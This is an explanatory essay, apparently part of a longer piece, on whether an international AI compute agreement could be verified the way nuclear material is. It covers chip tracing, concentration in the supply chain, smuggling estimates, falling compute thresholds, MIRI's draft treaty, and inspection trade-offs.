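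To detect hidden collections of chips, they keep the core of the 2023 scheme, in which inspectors would trace the locations and owners of random samples of chips from the factory to destruction. People with only a few chips might be exempt. A treaty could add tamper-resistant servers that block forbidden work, so that a stolen server would be of little use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence would provide further checks.

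They are more sceptical than the earlier paper about searching for buildings. They give satellite images, site inspections, cameras and checks of building plans only a supporting role, because a determined state could get around them, for example by building underground or spreading the training over many small sites. Tracing the chips would still work in those cases. Whistleblowers might also help, since more than 200 people contributed to each of three well-known models that the paper lists, though automation may shrink such teams.

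Counting chips avoids measurement error, but accounting for their use brings it back. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips available for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares jobs that explain 6.48 million. The unexplained tenth could be idle time, repairs or inefficient software, or 1,000 chips working all month on something secret. Sensors on the power supply could narrow down the explanation, but Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error. This accounting is the closest thing in AI to a uranium balance, though nothing like a conservation law guarantees that declared and available chip-hours will match.

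*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips. The methods it lists include measuring power, heat and network traffic. Its commentary cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent and lists tamper-proof cameras, controls built into the chips and resident inspectors as likely parts of a workable combination of methods.

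Controls built into chips are the least ready of these. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have several times broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues also call existing chips a challenge, and suggest that inspectors might trace many of them retroactively. Other proposals avoid the problem by tracking chips from the factory. Under the plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), companies would register every powerful chip when they make it, and customs officers would check shipments against the register and seize undeclared hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inventory audits and continuous monitoring inside chip factories.

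A register started today would omit every accelerator sold before it, and that quantity is growing quickly. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had 25 times the computing power of the 80,000 H100s in the example.

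## Scarcity, production bottlenecks and the amount that matters for AI accelerators

Inspectors can search for a secret bomb programme because weapon-usable material is rare and only a few kinds of plant can make it. Advanced accelerators come from a handful of companies, which may be an even narrower bottleneck. But the chips are not rare, and nobody can say how many would be too many, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

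### From design to finished chip

Chip designers usually pay other companies to make their chips. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the total for five large designers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000.

A chip factory prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a process called lithography. Printing the finest patterns efficiently takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. According to Sastry and colleagues, the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

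Most of the factories that make advanced AI chips belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC still has the vast majority of the world's leading-edge capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that they can feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have made nearly all of it. In the last step, called packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies this packaging as the main limit on production in late 2024 and early 2025, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections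 to replace it.

| Step | Companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Five with large shipments, led by Nvidia | Orders to factories |
| EUV lithography machines | One, ASML | Machines sold, and where they stand |
| Leading-edge factories | TSMC, with Samsung far behind | Wafers started and good chips cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Stacks sold to each buyer |
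| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Mainly TSMC | Finished accelerators |

Because different companies make the processors and the memory, inspectors can check chip production against memory sales. An H100 contains one large processor and five working stacks of memory, so a company that secretly made 10,000 H100s would need 50,000 stacks from another company, usually in another country. To hide the chips, someone would have to falsify the books of at least two companies. This check is weaker than a conservation law, because the number of stacks varies between models, some stacks fail, and a few accelerators use other kinds of memory.

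Inspectors would learn more from records of memory and packaging than from records of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. The rest of that production went into phones, laptops and other products. About 60 chips the size of the H100's processor fit on a wafer, so 100,000 of them would take some 1,700 wafers if every chip worked. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month and could fit those 1,700 in between its other orders.

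### One supplier or fifty-nine

Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. Nuclear inspectors have never had so few suppliers to track. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States cooperated, the parties to an agreement could therefore monitor almost every advanced accelerator as it was made.

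The comparison favours chips, but it leaves out what a cheat needs. Kemp's objection to nuclear export controls was that a 1960s centrifuge is good enough for a bomb, and older chips might likewise be good enough to train a forbidden model. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made without EUV machines, does a little less than a third of the H100's operations per second, so three of them replace roughly one H100 and draw nearly twice as much electricity. That inefficiency would hurt a company that competes on price, but a government with a secret programme might accept it, much as Iraq accepted the waste of its calutrons.

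Even the older chips need a large factory, however, so Kemp's objection carries over least well to chipmaking. A leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, a thousand times as much as Kemp's small centrifuge plant, and even a factory a generation or two behind needs hundreds of specialised machines from foreign suppliers, as well as engineers who have spent years raising the share of working chips. A state would therefore struggle to hide a chip factory, though it could hide some wafers in a declared one.

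Relying on a single supplier also makes the verification system fragile. Inspectors lose little when one of 20 countries that make a controlled valve stops cooperating, but if the Netherlands or Taiwan left a chip agreement, inspectors could no longer monitor the production step that made the others easy to check.

### What China can make

China has the strongest reason to build its own supply chain, because American rules restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest how far it has come. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on its own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus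 2 in Tennessee.

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has produced advanced chips without EUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. This takes longer and spoils more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software is a further obstacle because programs for Chinese accelerators are bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but notes that they can train models on Chinese ones at extra cost.

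Huawei has a small share of the world market, but in late 2025 it was shipping 100,000 H100-equivalents about every 70 days. An agreement without China would leave out enough production for several very large training runs a year, even if the rest of the world's factories reported every chip.

It is uncertain how long chipmaking will stay concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or limit AI, and finds that treaties would depend most on the least mature ones, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips that count operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such devices, and another four years to spread them widely. If the companies began now, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that chipmaking may stay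 concentrated for about that long. If several countries can make their own chips before the meters arrive, the meters would cover only those who agreed to install them.

### Many chips, with ordinary owners

The nine nuclear-armed states own about 97% of the world's weapon-usable material. Ownership of AI accelerators is also concentrated, but less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant part of it to a group labelled "Other".

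Knowing who owns the chips also reveals little about how they are used. The five companies rent accelerators to customers, run their own AI laboratories, and use the chips for products such as search and choosing advertisements. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses takes the most chips. *AI Chip Owners* notes that its companion map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available for anyone to rent.

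The five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation in December 2025, or 38%, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million. Inspectors who monitored every chip these developers used would still have missed about 10 million H100-equivalents that were held by others or used for other purposes.

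HEU has no comparable ordinary demand. An undeclared enrichment plant is itself a danger signal, partly because few businesses need one, whereas a bank, a film studio or a university may have good reasons to buy 1,000 accelerators. A treaty could create a similar signal by requiring owners to register every powerful chip, so that an unregistered one would be a violation whatever its use. But thousands of innocent owners would then have to register their chips, and inspectors would spend much of their time on clerical mistakes.

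Output is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, and there are weak signs of a further slowdown. The five designers in Voronoi's chart shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 50,000 a day. If output has grown at Epoch AI's rate since then, it is now above 120,000 a day.

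The operator of a commercial enrichment plant would have to rearrange it before making bomb material, and inspectors might notice the change. AI chip factories need no such change, because they already ship the finished product.

### Smuggled chips

Export controls have partly tested chip tracking since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval). The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing power. For comparison, 3% of the world's weapon-usable uranium and plutonium would be more than 3,000 significant quantities.

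The estimate combines two sets of evidence. One consists of indictments and press reports that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents from legitimate supply chains. The other comes from reporters who have counted sellers inside China and asked how many chips each one handles. Both sets should describe the same flow, and the two resulting ranges overlap.

The Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, at another 111,000, make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed case resembles a material balance that failed to close. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore-based cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China. As with the uranium at Jaber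 Ibn Hayan, even an exact count would not by itself explain the discrepancy.

The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that investigators notice is uncertain. Epoch AI puts this share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, the 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 at the 80% rate and 2.8 million at the 10% rate. Epoch AI then discounts for false allegations and failed shipments.

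Trade records offer a rough cross-check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The IAEA looks for the same kind of mismatch when it compares two states' reports of a nuclear shipment. Customs offices do not all classify goods in the same way, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all $3 billion. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate.

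Smuggling on this scale is strong evidence against relying on company records and export licences alone. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because one country imposes the current controls and the buyers' government does not want to enforce them. Selling smuggled accelerators is legal within China, and reporters found dozens of distributors advertising them online. If China joined an agreement and punished such sales, the open market would close. Inspectors would then have to worry about cheating by the government itself, which would not need distributors or advertisements.

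### The amount that keeps shrinking

Physics sets the scale of the significant quantity. Below a certain mass, plutonium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a skilled designer can lower that mass only so far by compressing the metal. After decades of argument and weapons design, the IAEA's figure of 8 kg and the Natural Resources Defense Council's 1 kg differ by a factor of eight.

In AI the corresponding quantity is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model with some dangerous ability. Nobody knows that number, and it falls as developers find better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that developers need about six times fewer operations each year to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, the number would fall eightfold, the ratio of 8 kg to 1 kg, in 14 months.

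Suppose that a treaty treated $10^{26}$ operations as the dangerous amount. An H100 can perform about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. Chips rarely reach their peak because they wait for data and for one another, so suppose that they average 35% of it. With 100,000 chips, the time is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

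or about 33 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent by operations on shorter, 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. A developer who trained entirely in that format would need about 17 days. The unit in the ledger therefore does not fix how long a given stock of chips would take to train a model.

A hundred thousand H100-equivalents was about 0.6% of the stock in operation at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, no single site had that many until September 2024, and the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. The median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for six clusters of that size.

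The table assumes that the number of operations needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year. It gives the operations needed to match a model that took $10^{26}$ at the start, and the number of chips needed to perform them in 33 days. The last column applies the IAEA's sampling formula to a world list of 16 million chips, and gives the number inspectors would have to ask to see for a 90% chance of picking at least one that the cheat had taken from its declared place.

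| Years later | Operations needed | H100s for 33 days | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | 100,000 | 370 |
| 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 17,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,800 | 13,000 |
| 3 | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 460 | 79,000 |

In three years, a cheat goes from needing to fill one of the world's largest data centres to needing to fill a few dozen racks, and the inspectors' work grows more than 200-fold. The trend may slow, and a past average is a poor guide to any particular ability. But the trend would have to slow a great deal for a fixed threshold to last as long as the significant quantity, which the IAEA has used since the 1970s.

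Recent experience suggests that the frontier depends less on computing than outsiders had thought. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run in mid-2026 would have used about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, that the company trained most of its Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under $10^{26}$ operations, which is less than a twenty-fifth of the trend figure.

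Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, and adds that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors therefore cannot reliably work out how much computing went into a model from its abilities, whereas they can work out how much plutonium a reactor made from its heat. To measure the computing, they would need the developer's records or instruments in the data centre.

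A threshold for a single training run also does not cover other uses of the same chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 roughly equally between research and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Those experiments presumably produce many of the better methods. A developer who stayed below a limit on final runs could use the rest of its computing to find ways to train more capable models with less computing.

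### Where proposals draw the line

Governments and researchers have chosen very different thresholds for different purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it, and places extra duties on the developer. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations.

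The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposes much lower limits in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can make it safely, which may take decades. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

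| Threshold | Rule | H100s that reach it in 33 days |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | US executive order, revoked: report | 100,000 |
| $10^{25}$ | EU AI Act: extra duties | 10,000 |
| $10^{24}$ | MIRI's draft: prohibit above | 1,000 |
| $10^{22}$ | MIRI's draft: approve and monitor above | 10 |

MIRI set the limits low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and a threshold that was too high could be disastrous. Some models that anyone can download were trained with more computation than the strict limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. MIRI accepts that negotiators may change the numbers.

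The low limit makes verification harder, because about 92 H100s running for a year would reach $10^{24}$ operations. Baker's estimate of how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year assumed that a violation needed at least 10,000 chips for a year. If 92 chips were enough, and the world had 16 million, inspectors who relied on random checks would have to examine about 400,000 a year, more than twice the number of items and seals that Baker says the IAEA checks. MIRI's draft would supplement random checks by gathering existing chips into facilities where instruments could monitor all of them.

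The draft's biggest difficulty is that developers could train stronger models outside those facilities over time. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{24}$ in about two and a half years, and would then fall below the limit. MIRI therefore proposes to restrict research too, including work on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence. It would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This part of the plan has no physical bottleneck, because a researcher with a new idea needs no rare material and leaves no trace that a sampling cloth could pick up. Limits on chips would slow the experiments that test such ideas, but it is hard to say by how much.

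*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could use capability tests to see when a developer had matched an earlier model with less compute, and then lower the threshold. This is sensible, but the panel would act only after someone had shown that the old threshold was too high. The threshold would therefore need a wide safety margin, so it would have to be lower from the start, and inspectors would have more chips to check.

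### Can anyone be kept out?

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are excludable in a way that data and algorithms are not, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips are still not comparable to fissile material, because no input to AI is as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Export cartels work only if their members control something that nobody else can get without them. The commentary argues that the dominance of TSMC, ASML and Nvidia is temporary, that smugglers already evade the controls, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips.

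The figures on smuggling and efficiency support much of this. But the commentary is wrong to describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium is common, and bomb material is scarce largely because of industrial and political barriers, which did not stop Pakistan or North Korea. Fissile material is therefore less excludable than the commentary assumes. China's 10% share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 also suggests that chip controls exclude somewhat better than the commentary acknowledges.

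The stronger part of the case is that a state may gain less by hiding chips than by hiding plutonium. One crude bomb changes a state's position in the world, whereas AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips would give its owner a modest advantage, and inspectors could tolerate much more uncertainty about chips than about plutonium. The commentary instead concludes that governments should drop the nuclear model and work through bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

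MIRI disagrees with the commentary mainly about the stakes. MIRI thinks that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and the commentary concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Better counting of chips would not settle this disagreement, because anyone who expects a threshold of that kind will want near-certainty about hidden chips, even if getting it takes measures that others would find absurd.

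MIRI argues that its proposal is feasible because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could track new chips from the factory and find old ones using intelligence agencies, electricity records and surprise inspections. MIRI believes that its proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today", but adds that advances in AI capabilities or methods could weaken the plan, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The caveat about advances matters a great deal because the draft dates from November 2025, and at the sixfold rate developers now need about a sixth of the computing they needed then for the same result.

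Both sides largely agree that published models are another gap. Sastry and colleagues point out that a person with modest expertise can use a published model without training one, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Nuclear weapons designs have also leaked, but a state that obtains one still has to make the fissile material. Controlling chips can therefore delay a dangerous ability more reliably than it can prevent its spread, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that societies use the delay to prepare.

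### Three inspections or seven

If no count of chips will be complete, governments must decide how much doubt to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) compares this choice with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered extra assurance, but they also created opportunities for spying.

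Scientific evidence could inform the choice between these numbers but not settle it. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and that five were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 55% chance. Neither chance is obviously high enough, and governments had to weigh the risks to decide whether the increase was worth four more opportunities to spy. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty the governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

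Daley expects the same argument over computing thresholds, about how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Opponents of an agreement could treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a state might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible, and made favourable assumptions about how easily a state could do it. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and the consequences of being caught.

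Secrecy makes the bargain harder because the data needed for verification is also sensitive. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same data could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or how a company runs its most valuable process. If a government withholds data for fear of spying, doubt about its compliance grows and its rivals demand more access. Better analysis could worsen the problem by extracting more secrets from the same records. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a site complied, but concedes that nobody has shown that such systems can work against a determined state.

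Daley argues that training computation is a workable target for inspectors in the near term, because a large run needs chips, electricity and coordination that leave evidence before the model is finished. This approach will not work indefinitely, partly because developers can now improve a model's answers without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it responds. Daley asks only that an agreement make serious cheating detectable early enough for the other side to respond, which is a weaker aim than reaching the IAEA's broader conclusion.

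Technical experts could start work before diplomats agree on numbers. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles, which states could revise as they learned. If the number of chips needed for a forbidden run fell sixfold each year, and a group took even two years to agree on how to detect such a run, the run would by then need only 1/36 as many chips as when the group started.
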